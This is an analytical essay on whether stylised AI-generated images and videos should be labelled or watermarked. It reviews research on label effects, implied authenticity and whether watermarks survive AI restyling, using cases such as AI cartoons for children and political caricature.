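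The dispute returned in April 2026 with Fairplay's *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026), a letter to the heads of Google and YouTube. According to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026), 135 organisations and around 100 experts signed it. The letter complains that creators do not have to disclose AI use in a bizarre video of animals diving into pools, or in an "educational" one where animated children clean their teeth with toothbrushes made of teeth. Its first demand is that YouTube clearly label all AI-generated content. The other demands go much further. Fairplay wants YouTube to:

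- keep AI-generated videos off YouTube Kids, its app for children
- remove AI-generated videos aimed at children from the main site
- stop recommending AI-generated content to anyone under 18
- give parents a switch that turns such content off
- stop investing in AI-generated videos for children

YouTube replied that it limits AI-generated content on YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and lets parents block channels. It also defended its rule that creators must disclose realistic AI content. A spokesperson said the company was developing AI labels for YouTube Kids but gave no timeline (Gioino, 2026, *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*).

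In May YouTube made its labels more prominent, but only for photorealistic videos. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026), issued on 28 May, called this a step in the right direction but said it missed the "mesmerizing, animated junk" in children's feeds. It also said research shows that "disclosures like these are ineffective for kids". The April letter had already pointed out that many of the children watching cannot read.

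Fairplay objects to the exemption for animation but doesn't think that ending it would protect young children. Its claim that disclosure doesn't work on children may be too broad. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* found that a notice on a sponsored video made children more likely to recognise it as advertising, especially if they remembered the notice. But that notice was a warning that someone was trying to sell them something. A toddler learns nothing from the words "AI-generated", and even a child who understood them might keep watching, because knowing how the dancing shapes were made doesn't make them less absorbing.

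A label also doesn't address most of the harm that the letter describes. Fairplay says that these videos capture children's attention and take time away from sleep, play and other people. A label seems more relevant to the letter's claim that the videos distort children's sense of reality, but knowing that a picture is AI-generated doesn't tell a child which details are wrong. For example, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky showed the Brookings webinar a cartoon horse with two arms as well as four legs, which could mislead children about how many limbs a horse has.

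It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from AI. The letter acknowledges that "there is much we don't know" about the effects of AI content on children. Radesky said that children who watch lower-quality media have a higher risk of behavioural and sleep problems, but this is a correlation and concerns poor-quality media generally. The letter says that only about 5% of YouTube videos labelled as educational contain high-quality educational content, but the 2020 report it links to predates today's video generators. David Lowenstein, a former executive at the public broadcaster PBS Kids, told the webinar that what matters is whether someone designed a programme around child development, and that AI could help people do this well.

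If quality is the problem, it makes more sense to check the videos themselves. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) describes a benchmark for software that does this, covering 26 risks in six categories. Such software could flag a disturbing cartoon without determining whether AI drew it, but it would do little about large numbers of videos that are merely empty.

The best argument for labelling these cartoons is that a parent choosing a video could use a clear label to avoid AI content. But parents often put on a video so that they can cook or work, and then YouTube's recommendations determine what plays next. A switch that blocks AI cartoons would still work when the parent was in another room. To build one, YouTube would have to know which cartoons came from AI, and its current rule gives it no reliable way to find out.

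### Openly artificial political cartoons

Governments and campaigns can also use content that nobody takes for a recording, such as the White House's Ghibli-style cartoon of a woman crying during an immigration arrest. People offended by it presumably objected to a government mocking someone's distress. They would have felt the same if a staff illustrator had drawn it, so an AI label would not have addressed their objection.

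Openly artificial videos can reach very large audiences. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) opens with an AI melodrama about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat, which has had 186.5 million views. Li and Banks also describe earlier research that identified "authority satire" as one genre of AI video on TikTok and Instagram, including clips of authority figures as toddlers. A political cartoon might spread as widely as the cat video, but view counts don't show whether it changes anyone's mind.

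The closest evidence on whether a label would weaken such persuasion comes from a study of text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

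The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, even though 92.0% of the people who saw a label believed it. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

Gallegos and colleagues estimated that, on average, support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could therefore have reduced the increase by up to about 1.7 points, or less than a fifth, but probably not by more.

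These were reasoned arguments, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them, so people could judge them on their merits, whoever wrote them. A joke may work the same way, because viewers who find a caricature of a minister funny may not care who drew it. But Gallegos and colleagues suggest that knowing who wrote a logical, factual text may affect readers' responses unusually little, and they expect AI authorship to matter more for messages that sound more human. A cartoon relies more on feeling than on evidence, so viewers might like it less if they knew that AI had drawn it. The researchers also chose issues on which few people had firm views, while many people who see a partisan cartoon have already taken a side.

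If a label did make political cartoons less persuasive, that would not clearly be an improvement, because persuading people with honest caricature is a normal part of politics. The label would put cartoonists at a disadvantage only because they used AI, and it would not affect a crueller cartoon drawn by hand.

### Degrading drawings of real people

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a comic-book drawing of a colleague in a degrading scene and sends it round the office. Everyone who receives it knows it is a drawing, but the colleague never agreed to appear in it and still has to face people who laughed at it. An "AI-generated" label would tell her co-workers almost nothing new and would not make her feel less humiliated.

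If the picture were photorealistic, a label could at least stop people from thinking that the scene had happened, though the rest of the injury would remain. The drawing doesn't mislead anyone about that, so a label can't reduce the injury in this way.

Something similar happened with realistic videos that were obviously fake. Li and Banks mention that OpenAI's Sora 2 generated clips of dead public figures, including Robin Williams and Martin Luther King Jr., and that their families fought to protect their dignity. Few viewers could have mistaken the clips for new recordings of living men, and Sora put a logo on every video. The families objected to how other people were using their relatives, so a clearer logo would not have satisfied them.

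YouTube's *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* says that a label alone may not be enough to prevent harm, and that YouTube removes some synthetic media whether or not it is labelled. Removal, harassment rules and consent requirements all suit the colleague's case better than a label, because they address the harm the picture does to her.

These remedies require someone to distinguish abuse from ordinary caricature, which can be difficult. The minister in the bribe cartoon may feel humiliated too, but as a public official he has to put up with more ridicule than an office worker does. An AI label would not help, since both drawings would carry the same one.

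### The argument from false belief

These cases seem to support a general argument for exempting stylised content:

1. An AI label tells viewers only that AI made or altered the content.
2. This information is useful only when it corrects a false belief about the content's origin.
3. Nobody has a false belief about the origin of obviously stylised content.
4. A label on such content is therefore useless, and because labels have costs, no rule should require one.

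The first premise is true of ordinary process labels. The third is true only if "origin" means whether a camera or microphone recorded the content. Viewers know that a cartoon isn't a recording, but they may wrongly think a person drew it. When Gallegos and colleagues gave participants no information about the author, 39% thought a human had written the AI-generated message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many people probably make similar mistakes about drawings.

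A defender of the argument could reply that only one kind of false belief matters, the belief that content is a recording. The third premise would then be close to true for cartoons, at least for adults. But the second premise would become much harder to accept, because it would mean that people have no other good reason to want to know whether AI made something. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which users generally wanted platforms to label all AI-generated content. Whether that preference justifies a legal duty depends on what people would do with the information, since a preference isn't enough by itself.

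### Supporting human artists

Some people want to spend their money and attention on work by other people, perhaps because they admire the skill involved or want illustrators to be able to earn a living. If they wrongly believe that a person drew a picture, they may support something they would rather not, even though the picture misleads them about nothing else.

A style exemption works badly for these viewers because it removes the label from drawings and animation, where AI competes directly with illustrators and animators. They also need a label they can see when they choose what to watch or buy, so a machine-readable mark alone is not enough. This is probably the best reason to put visible labels on harmless cartoons.

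Labels may also affect which work people choose. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label. Lower engagement with AI work could help human artists, but it also gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. A simple label may also be unfair to an animator who draws every character by hand and uses AI only for the backgrounds.

Artists who don't use AI could instead label their own work as human-made, as organic farmers label their food. This would spare everyone else a legal duty. But a dishonest seller could copy the label, and artists would have to prove how they worked because other people had started using AI.

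Platforms sometimes disclose AI use for reasons other than realism. YouTube Music began labelling AI-generated songs in October 2026, according to *YouTube Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming* (Bonggolto, 2026). A listener who hears an invented singer perform an invented song has no false belief about a real event, but may still care whether a musician made the song.

### Filtering feeds

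Other people want to see less AI content. Listeners can use the YouTube Music labels to decide which songs to skip, but the labels do not filter those songs out. Bonk (2026), in *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, responded, "Now please let us hide all of it." YouTube's video service does not filter out AI content either. Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, suggests partial measures such as limiting time on Shorts. Li and Banks report that Pinterest has introduced filtering tools for AI content, and that the "Not interested" buttons on other platforms often seem ineffective.

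Filtering is a stronger reason for machine-readable marks than for visible labels. A filter works before anyone sees the content, so it needs either a signal that software can read or a disclosure by the uploader that the platform stores. Once someone has turned the filter on, a notice on each cartoon adds little. But if stylised content carries no mark and creators don't have to disclose that it is AI-generated, the filter will miss many of the cartoons that parents and other users want to avoid.

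A filter based on AI use would also be crude. It would hide a carefully made educational cartoon with AI backgrounds but leave in bad cartoons made without AI. Users who choose the filter can accept that trade-off for themselves, but a platform's decision to impose it on everyone is harder to justify.

### Holding makers to account

The April letter also says that YouTube's disclosure system has "failed to hold creators accountable". An AI label does little to hold creators accountable, because it shows that someone used AI but not who. The White House posted its cartoon under its own name, so everyone already knew whom to criticise. If an anonymous account posted a cartoon attacking a candidate, voters would learn more from a notice saying who paid for it than from an AI label, and they would need that notice just as much if a person had drawn the cartoon.

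Disclosure can still help outsiders see what a platform distributes. If every AI cartoon carried a readable mark, researchers could measure how often YouTube recommends these cartoons to children without judging each video by eye. Advertisers could refuse to fund channels that publish thousands of them, and YouTube could change how it pays those channels. A label alone does not currently affect what a channel earns. Fairplay reports that the most-watched AI slop channels aimed at children earn more than $4.25 million a year.

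## What viewers infer from a missing label

A label on one post can change how people see the posts around it. Someone who scrolls past several images labelled "AI-generated" may conclude that the next image, which has no label, is genuine. Researchers call this implied authenticity. A style exemption leaves more AI content unlabelled, and the missing label could make some of that content more convincing.

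### The implied truth effect

The idea that viewers infer something from a missing label comes from research on fact-checking. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began putting "disputed" tags on headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Fact-checkers can't check every headline, so an untagged one may have passed a check or never had one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that a rational reader should trust untagged headlines slightly more once the tags exist.

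Suppose half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine a random fifth of them without error. They will tag 10 of the 50 false headlines. Of the 90 untagged headlines, 50 are true, so the chance that an untagged headline is true rises from 50% to about 56%. The more headlines readers think the fact-checkers have examined, the more they should trust the untagged ones.

To see whether people reason this way, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Participants who saw warnings on six of the false headlines believed those six less than a control group did, but believed the headlines without warnings more. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) puts the fall in belief at 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rise at 0.011, about a third as large.

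A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in the headlines they would consider sharing. But when the researchers also put "TRUE" tags on some of the true headlines, the rise for untagged headlines reversed slightly. Readers could now tell that a headline with no tag was unchecked.

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on AI media might have a similar "implied un-manipulated effect". The comparison isn't exact, because a fact-check is about whether a claim is true, while an AI label is about how a picture was made. A viewer who believes a post because it has no AI label has to infer first that the picture isn't AI-generated, and then that the post is therefore true. Better labelling makes the first inference safer but not the second, since a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

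### Effects on the labelled post

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans to test how labels affect the posts that carry them. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, with or without a label below it. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or otherwise engage with it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

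The first experiment compared labels modelled on those platforms already used. The second combined statements about how the image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". The table shows how much belief changed, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers varied.

| Label or wording | Change in belief | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
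| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| "False" | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| **Second experiment, average effect of each statement** | | |
| Generated using AI | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Edited or digitally altered | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| Could mislead people | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.08 |
| **Second experiment, combined labels** | | |
| Generated using AI and could mislead | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |
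| Edited or altered and could mislead | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |

A fall of 0.14 would move a typical participant from the middle of the group to roughly the 44th percentile, so the effects are modest. In practice, a process label also works as a weak harm label. Every label lowered belief, including those that only described how the image was made, and participants said that all the labels helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true.

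The plain "AI-Generated" label had almost no effect on engagement. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. Liking, commenting and looking for more information barely changed either. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI did reduce sharing, liking and information-seeking. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies that found lower engagement, so the question isn't settled. What people say in a survey they would share may also differ from what they actually share.

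*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that detailed labels were clearer and more trusted than basic ones and did not reduce engagement. Participants were also more sceptical of images about high-stakes subjects than of images about trivial ones.

Some researchers have found that labels have no significant effect on belief. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, showed 1,018 Dutch adults invented stories about climate change or immigration, illustrated with AI images. One group saw a "Made with AI" label, which also said that the claim was misleading. On a seven-point scale, this group rated the image's credibility at 3.50 on average, against 3.72 for people who saw no label. Average belief in the claim was 2.84 with the label and 3.07 without it. Other groups saw fact-checks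 or notes from other users instead. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

But the differences between the AI label and no label are about an eighth of a standard deviation, close to what Wittenberg and colleagues found for "AI-Generated" with much larger groups. The Dutch result is therefore better evidence of a small effect than of no effect.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, report a clearer null result for political images. Their labels made people think that humans had played less part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it, but did not change how truthful people thought the images were or whether they intended to engage with them.

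Labels on news articles also have limited effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. A label attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale. The label also reduced readers' interest in the policy, but it did not reduce their support for it or make them more worried about misinformation in general. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that label effects could shrink as AI becomes familiar.

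In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency photo or a matching AI image, which was sometimes labeled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

### Effects on unlabelled posts

Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to detect side effects that an experiment using only misleading AI images would miss. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether the claim in each post was true. Half the images were AI-generated and half were made by people, and half of each kind accompanied a true claim. All the AI images looked realistic.

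The control group saw no labels. The labelling group saw "AI-Generated" on all 12 AI images. In the mislabelling group, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made images were wrongly labelled "AI-Generated". The table compares the control group with everyone who saw labels.

| Post | What happened when participants saw labels |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | They judged it correctly more often |
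| True claim, AI image | They wrongly rejected it more often |
| False claim, human-made image | They wrongly believed it more often |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images only slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9%) than when it didn't (82.1%), and the side effects of labeling outweighed this gain. On a measure of how well people told true claims from false ones, where 0 means guessing, people who saw labels scored 0.41 and the control group scored 0.47. That difference only just reached statistical significance, so it would be rash to conclude that labels make people worse judges overall. But there was no sign that labels encouraged people to think harder about whether posts were true. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that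 it was true.

In the labelling group, every AI image had a label, so anyone who concluded that an unlabelled picture was human-made was right. Their mistake was to treat human-made pictures as evidence that the claims were true. The labelling and mislabelling groups did not differ significantly on posts with human-made images. Choosing universal over tiered labelling would therefore probably not avoid this side effect, even if platforms enforced the rule perfectly. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the effect may also occur because labels direct people's attention to the dangers of AI and away from older tricks such as false captions. They also note that an earlier experiment with text headlines found no such side effect.

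Pawelczyk and colleagues tested implied authenticity more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

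Both labels lowered these ratings by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. After participants had seen a label, their ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This rise is about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect.

It isn't clear how much of that rise was a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of genuine photographs rose by 0.024, while ratings of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which was not statistically significant. If the labels mostly made people trust real photographs more, that would be a benefit, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two rises differed. The participants were also young and skilled with the internet, so the experiment provides little evidence about older users.

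*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports both main worries about labels with a much larger sample (11,044 people). When only some of the AI images in political news posts had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

Sanderson and colleagues found only limited evidence of implied authenticity, and they attribute this to two effects that roughly cancelled out. In their follow-up experiment, seeing labelled AI images made people more inclined to think that a human had made later unlabelled ones, but also more suspicious of images generally. If they are right, the overall effect on a real platform could go either way, depending on how much people trust its labels.

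The German figures give a rough estimate of when labels do more good than harm. An "AI-generated" label lowered an AI image's rating by 0.091 on a 0-to-1 scale, and exposure to labels raised the rating of an unlabelled image by 0.019 on average. If platforms label a share *c* of AI images, the total fall in ratings exceeds the total rise when 0.091*c* is greater than 0.019(1 − *c*), or when *c* is above about 17%. Most platforms in Indicator's audit labelled a larger share than that, but Instagram labelled only 14% of the test images. The estimate is crude because people would presumably infer less from a missing label if they rarely saw labels. It also leaves out genuine photographs with false captions, which labels may make more believable.

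### A feed of 1,000 posts

None of these experiments appears to have compared feeds that label AI cartoons with feeds that don't. A worked example can at least show what viewers could infer from a missing label under each rule.

Suppose a feed of 1,000 images contains 500 photographs, 100 drawings by people, 150 photorealistic AI images and 250 stylised AI images, and platforms label 80% of the AI images that a rule covers. A universal rule covers all 400 AI images, and a tiered rule covers only the 150 photorealistic ones.

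| | Universal rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on photorealistic AI images | 120 | 120 |
| Labels on stylised AI images | 200 | 0 |
| AI share of unlabelled photo-like posts | 30 of 530 (5.7%) | 30 of 530 (5.7%) |
| AI share of unlabelled stylised posts | 50 of 150 (33%) | 250 of 350 (71%) |

With no labels, 23% of unlabelled photo-like posts would be AI-generated (150 of 650). Either rule cuts this share to 5.7%, so viewers would be right to trust an unlabelled photo-like image somewhat more than before. They would be wrong only if they treated the 5.7% as zero, or assumed that a real photograph must have an honest caption.

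The style exemption doesn't change the share of unlabelled photo-like posts that are AI-generated. Viewers can see whether an image looks like a photograph, and leaving cartoons unlabelled doesn't add any fakes to the photo-like group. The share does depend on how many of the photorealistic AI images get labels. At the 61% labelling rate in Rijsbosch and colleagues' upload test, it would be about 10% in the example. At the rate of about a third that they found for deep fakes on risky topics, it would be about 17%. A regulator worried about implied authenticity would do more good by getting platforms to label the photorealistic images they miss than by extending the rule to cartoons.

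The exemption makes a large difference for stylised images. Under the tiered rule, 71% of unlabelled stylised posts are AI-generated, the same share as if there were no labels, so viewers learn nothing from a missing label about who made the image. Under the universal rule, the share falls to a third.

### Viewers who don't know the rule

These figures are based on the assumption that viewers know what the rule covers. A viewer who knows that drawings are exempt will infer nothing from a missing label on a drawing, but one who thinks that every AI image should have a label may assume that a person drew it, which will usually be wrong under the tiered rule.

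This is a real drawback for people who want to support human artists. They may already be inclined to mistake AI work for human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when artworks have no labels, people tend to like the same ones they credit to humans, whatever their actual source. It isn't known whether people like a work more because they think a human made it, or think a human made it because they like it. Either way, a missing label would give them another reason to credit a person with an AI drawing they enjoyed.

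The mistake matters less for deception about real events, because the cartoon still doesn't look like a recording. The danger would be greater if viewers drew the same conclusion from every missing label, regardless of what the image looked like. Across the whole feed, 12% of unlabelled posts are AI-generated under the universal rule and 32% under the tiered one. A viewer who assumed that "no label means no AI" would be wrong much more often under the tiered rule, though mostly about cartoons.

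Many viewers may not know the rule. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held focus groups with 18 people, some of whom had never heard of AI labels. A few said they would lose trust in a labelling system more quickly if it missed obviously AI-generated images. A tiered rule would leave many such images unlabelled on purpose. Viewers who didn't know about the exemption could take every unlabelled AI cartoon as a sign that the system wasn't working.

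Viewers who think a labelling system is broken would trust its labels less, but they might also be protected from implied authenticity, since they should not read much into a missing label. In the survey, 67.3% of the labelling group thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, although there were none. Yet participants still relied on the labels, so doubts about a system may not stop it from influencing people.

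One focus group participant wanted labels on AI images of politicians and global events but didn't care about labels on images of a dog, a pie or a car. The groups struggled to turn this into a rule. They worried about borderline cases, such as images that would upset only a few people, and about what viewers would infer if only some AI images had labels. Most participants decided that all AI images should be labelled. In the survey, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

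This is a good argument against asking platforms to decide which images are harmless. It is a weaker argument against a style exemption, because people can usually agree on whether an image is a cartoon even when they disagree about whether it is harmful. The focus groups were also small, their members were unusually interested in technology, and the researchers had framed the discussion around misinformation. Still, "all AI images have a label" is much easier to remember than a rule with exceptions, and viewers can interpret a missing label correctly only if they remember the rule.

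Platforms could explain the exemption, but that may not be enough. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, write that in earlier research the implied truth effect persisted even after participants had heard how the labelling policy worked. Visibly marking genuine content, much like Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" tags, looks more promising. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on some videos when signed metadata confirms it. If such notices became common, viewers would have less reason to treat a photo without one as genuine. The notice would have to make clear that it applies to the recording and not the caption, or it could strengthen the belief that a real picture proves the claim made about it. It also wouldn't help with drawings, which don't come from a camera.

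### Label fatigue

The drawback of a universal rule is that viewers see more labels. In the example, it would label 320 of the 1,000 posts, while the tiered rule would label only the 120 photorealistic images. Both rules label those images, so the 200 extra labels would do no harm if viewers gave every label equal attention.

People may stop noticing labels if they see them often. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels have less effect with repeated exposure, but each of their own participants saw only one post, so they couldn't measure this for AI labels. Even with only one post to look at, some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' labelling group, half the posts had labels, and the labels still affected people's judgements. But a survey that asks about 24 posts in turn is very different from months of scrolling.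 Label fatigue is plausible, but these experiments don't show how many labels would cause it.

Labels also take some attention away from the picture. When Mitrevska and colleagues tracked the eyes of 30 people looking at portraits, labelled faces drew more but shorter fixations than unlabelled ones, with no increase in total viewing time. That distraction seems reasonable for a warning about a fabricated arrest, but less so for a notice on a cartoon fox.

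Extra labels might also change what people think a label means. Suppose 40 of the 120 labelled photorealistic images are misleading and none of the cartoons are. A third of labelled posts would be misleading under the tiered rule, compared with one in eight under the universal rule, so viewers who learned from experience would treat the label as less of a warning under the universal rule. That is a drawback if the aim is to warn people, but it could be an advantage if the aim is only to tell them how content was made, because they would be less likely to reject a true story just because it had an AI illustration. Viewers who judged labels on photorealistic images separately wouldn't need to change their minds, since those labels would mean the same under either rule.

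On these figures, a tiered rule protects viewers from fake photographs as well as a universal one does, with far fewer labels, but only if platforms sort the images correctly. Suppose that they misjudge 10% of the photorealistic AI images as stylised, perhaps because the images have the polished look of computer animation. Those 15 images would go unlabelled. Platforms would label 108 of the remaining 135, leaving 42 unlabelled in total instead of 30, and the AI share of unlabelled photo-like posts would rise from 5.7% to 7.7%. Platforms' poor record of labelling the images the rule covers has a larger effect, but a universal rule would avoid these misjudgements because nobody would have to decide whether an image looked real.

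## Changing the style to avoid the rule

Someone who posts an AI-generated image or video can change how realistic it looks through style transfer, which means redrawing it in another style while keeping its content. With one typed instruction, an AI editor can turn a photo-like street scene into a watercolour, or a watercolour into something like a photograph. An illustrator might need hours to do the same. If a rule exempts stylised content from labelling, almost anyone can easily avoid the label by changing the style.

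Changing the style of AI-generated media can cause three problems. A maker may choose a stylised look to avoid having to label the work. Someone may take a cartoon that was exempt from marking and make it realistic. Or restyling may damage a file's existing mark.

### Choosing a cartoon to escape the label

Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* (2026) says that YouTube's prominent label for photorealistic content gives musicians an "implicit incentive" to prefer stylised or animated AI visuals. The incentive may be weak, because YouTube says that a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings. But the article also mentions research in which listeners engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI-generated, even when people had composed it. A band that expects its audience to react this way has a reason to avoid the label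 even if YouTube does not penalise labelled videos.

Suppose the band planned a photorealistic AI video of a riot in its home city, then switched to ink animation to keep the label off the player. If the aim is to prevent deception, the rule has worked as intended, since nobody will take the animation for footage of a riot. Similarly, a sugar tax works when a manufacturer cuts the sugar in a drink to pay less tax, and the manufacturer's motive hardly matters. If the aim is to tell people how videos are made, the switch is a loss, because AI still made the video and fewer viewers will find out.

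The band would be evading the rule if it changed the look just enough to comply and the video still deceived people. For instance, someone could put a light comic-book filter over a fake photograph of the riot. Viewers would know that someone had altered the picture, but they might well take it for a filtered news photo and believe the riot happened, because people often put filters on genuine photos.

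A classifier that looks for photographic texture might not flag this filtered picture. The EU's test works better here, because the picture could still falsely appear truthful. A platform that bases its labels on appearance could reduce the problem by exempting only pictures that nobody would mistake for a filtered photograph and labelling the doubtful ones.

### From cartoon to photograph

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a cartoon of a minister accepting an envelope of cash in a car park. A week later, somebody else finds the cartoon online and uses a different tool to make it look like a photograph. The firm behind the generator could not have foreseen this when its system produced the cartoon.

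If cartoons are exempt only from visible labels, the rule still works because the photograph needs its own label. Exempting cartoons from machine-readable marks as well would cause problems. The table shows what a platform could find in the photograph.

| | The redrawing tool adds a mark | The redrawing tool adds no mark |
|---|---|---|
| **The cartoon had a mark** | The new mark, and perhaps the old one | The old mark, if it survived |
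| **The cartoon was exempt** | The new mark | Nothing |

The exemption matters most when the redrawing tool adds no mark. Even then, it makes a limited difference, because anyone with such a tool could probably have generated the fake photograph without starting from a cartoon. The cartoon helps mainly if the tool restyles pictures well but composes them poorly, or if the person redrawing the cartoon came across it and would not have invented the scene.

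Even so, providers would gain very little from leaving the mark off, and they can't predict which files will change form. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) reports tests in which an AI editor alters a watermarked still image and a video generator then animates the result. The cartoon could likewise become a realistic video after passing through several tools.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynthID-Image* that watermarking can help against misinformation because it is consistent, meaning that a company marks all its output with as few different watermarks as possible. Google was already marking all its AI-generated imagery this way, and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

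Like black-and-white line drawings, pixel art and logos are hard to watermark, according to Gowal and colleagues. They say that leaving some difficult images unmarked can allow a better balance between invisibility and durability for the rest. But their example of what a provider might skip is nearly uniform images, which software can identify from simple statistics, so it would not cover a full-colour cartoon of a minister in a car park.

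### Whether marks survive restyling

The value of marking the cartoon depends partly on whether the mark survives when someone redraws it. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026), a review, explains that many AI editors rebuild an image instead of retouching it, which tends to erase faint pixel changes that have little to do with the visible subject. A mark can last better if the provider builds it into the random noise that the generator turns into the picture.

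Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermarks that work through this starting noise. They ran images through five AI editors that made ordinary changes, including style transfer, without trying to remove the marks. At the main settings, detectors set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked images still found seven of the watermarks in 98.6% to 100% of edited images, and the eighth in 63% to 80%.

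Compression, blurring and similar changes after the edit increased the differences between the watermarks. Average detection fell to between 36% and 47% for the weakest watermark and was between 80% and 97% for three others. The remaining four stayed at 99% or above.

Lee and Cho used a score that includes this later damage. Style transfer was the most harmful of five kinds of edit in 77 of the 160 combinations they tried. But the differences between kinds of edit were mostly small. At the main settings, the most harmful kind scored at most about seven percentage points below the average.

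In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with three other watermarks and a recent editor. For pictures of everyday scenes, their instructions combined changes of style or lighting with small additions such as a butterfly. Detectors found the watermark in 61% to 75% of these pictures after editing. For pictures of bedrooms and churches, where the instructions changed the type of scene, they found it in only 16% to 42%. With a different editor, 95% to 100% of the same three kinds of watermark survived.

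Better detectors may not solve this. Wu and colleagues retrained two detectors on up to 3,200 edited images, and detection hardly improved. They concluded that the edits had destroyed the information detectors need, in which case no detector could recover it.

Training the editor to preserve watermarks worked much better, raising detection to between 97.8% and 100%. Detectors flagged at most 1.1% of the unmarked pictures that went through it, so it was not simply adding a mark to everything. The retrained editor's output stayed close to the original editor's, although it softened fine textures such as brush strokes in some pictures. A firm that offers restyling could therefore keep most of the marks already in its users' pictures.

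*PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) tested style edits separately, but measured how much of a watermark's hidden message a decoder could still read. Before editing, the decoder read 100% of the bits correctly for all four watermarks. After one style edit, it read 95%, 86%, 85% and 73%, where guessing would get about 50%. Style edits were the most damaging of the four kinds of edit for three of the watermarks.

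These figures measure the share of the watermark's bits that survive, not how often a detector finds the watermark. A detector doesn't need the whole message. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, 63 correct bits out of 100 were enough to count as a detection. A watermark that keeps 86% of its bits on average would usually pass such a test, though some pictures could still fail.

Watermarks may survive changes better in video, because a detector can combine evidence from many frames. *SPDMark* (2025) reports that its watermark remained detectable when AI regenerated 30% to 100% of a video's frames, although the decoder read a gradually smaller share of the bits correctly.

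None of these results is specifically about turning cartoons into photographs, so the watermark's survival rate in the minister's case is uncertain. The best figures may also be too optimistic for the watermarks in everyday use. Lee and Cho tested watermarks that work through the starting noise, whereas Google adds SynthID to finished images so that one system can serve many generators. A mark on the cartoon would improve the chances of tracing the photograph, but a platform could not count on finding the mark.

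### Restyling under EU law

Old marks matter less if the restyling tool adds a new one. The EU's marking duty covers AI systems that alter existing content, including genuine photographs, as well as those that create new content. It exempts standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's input.

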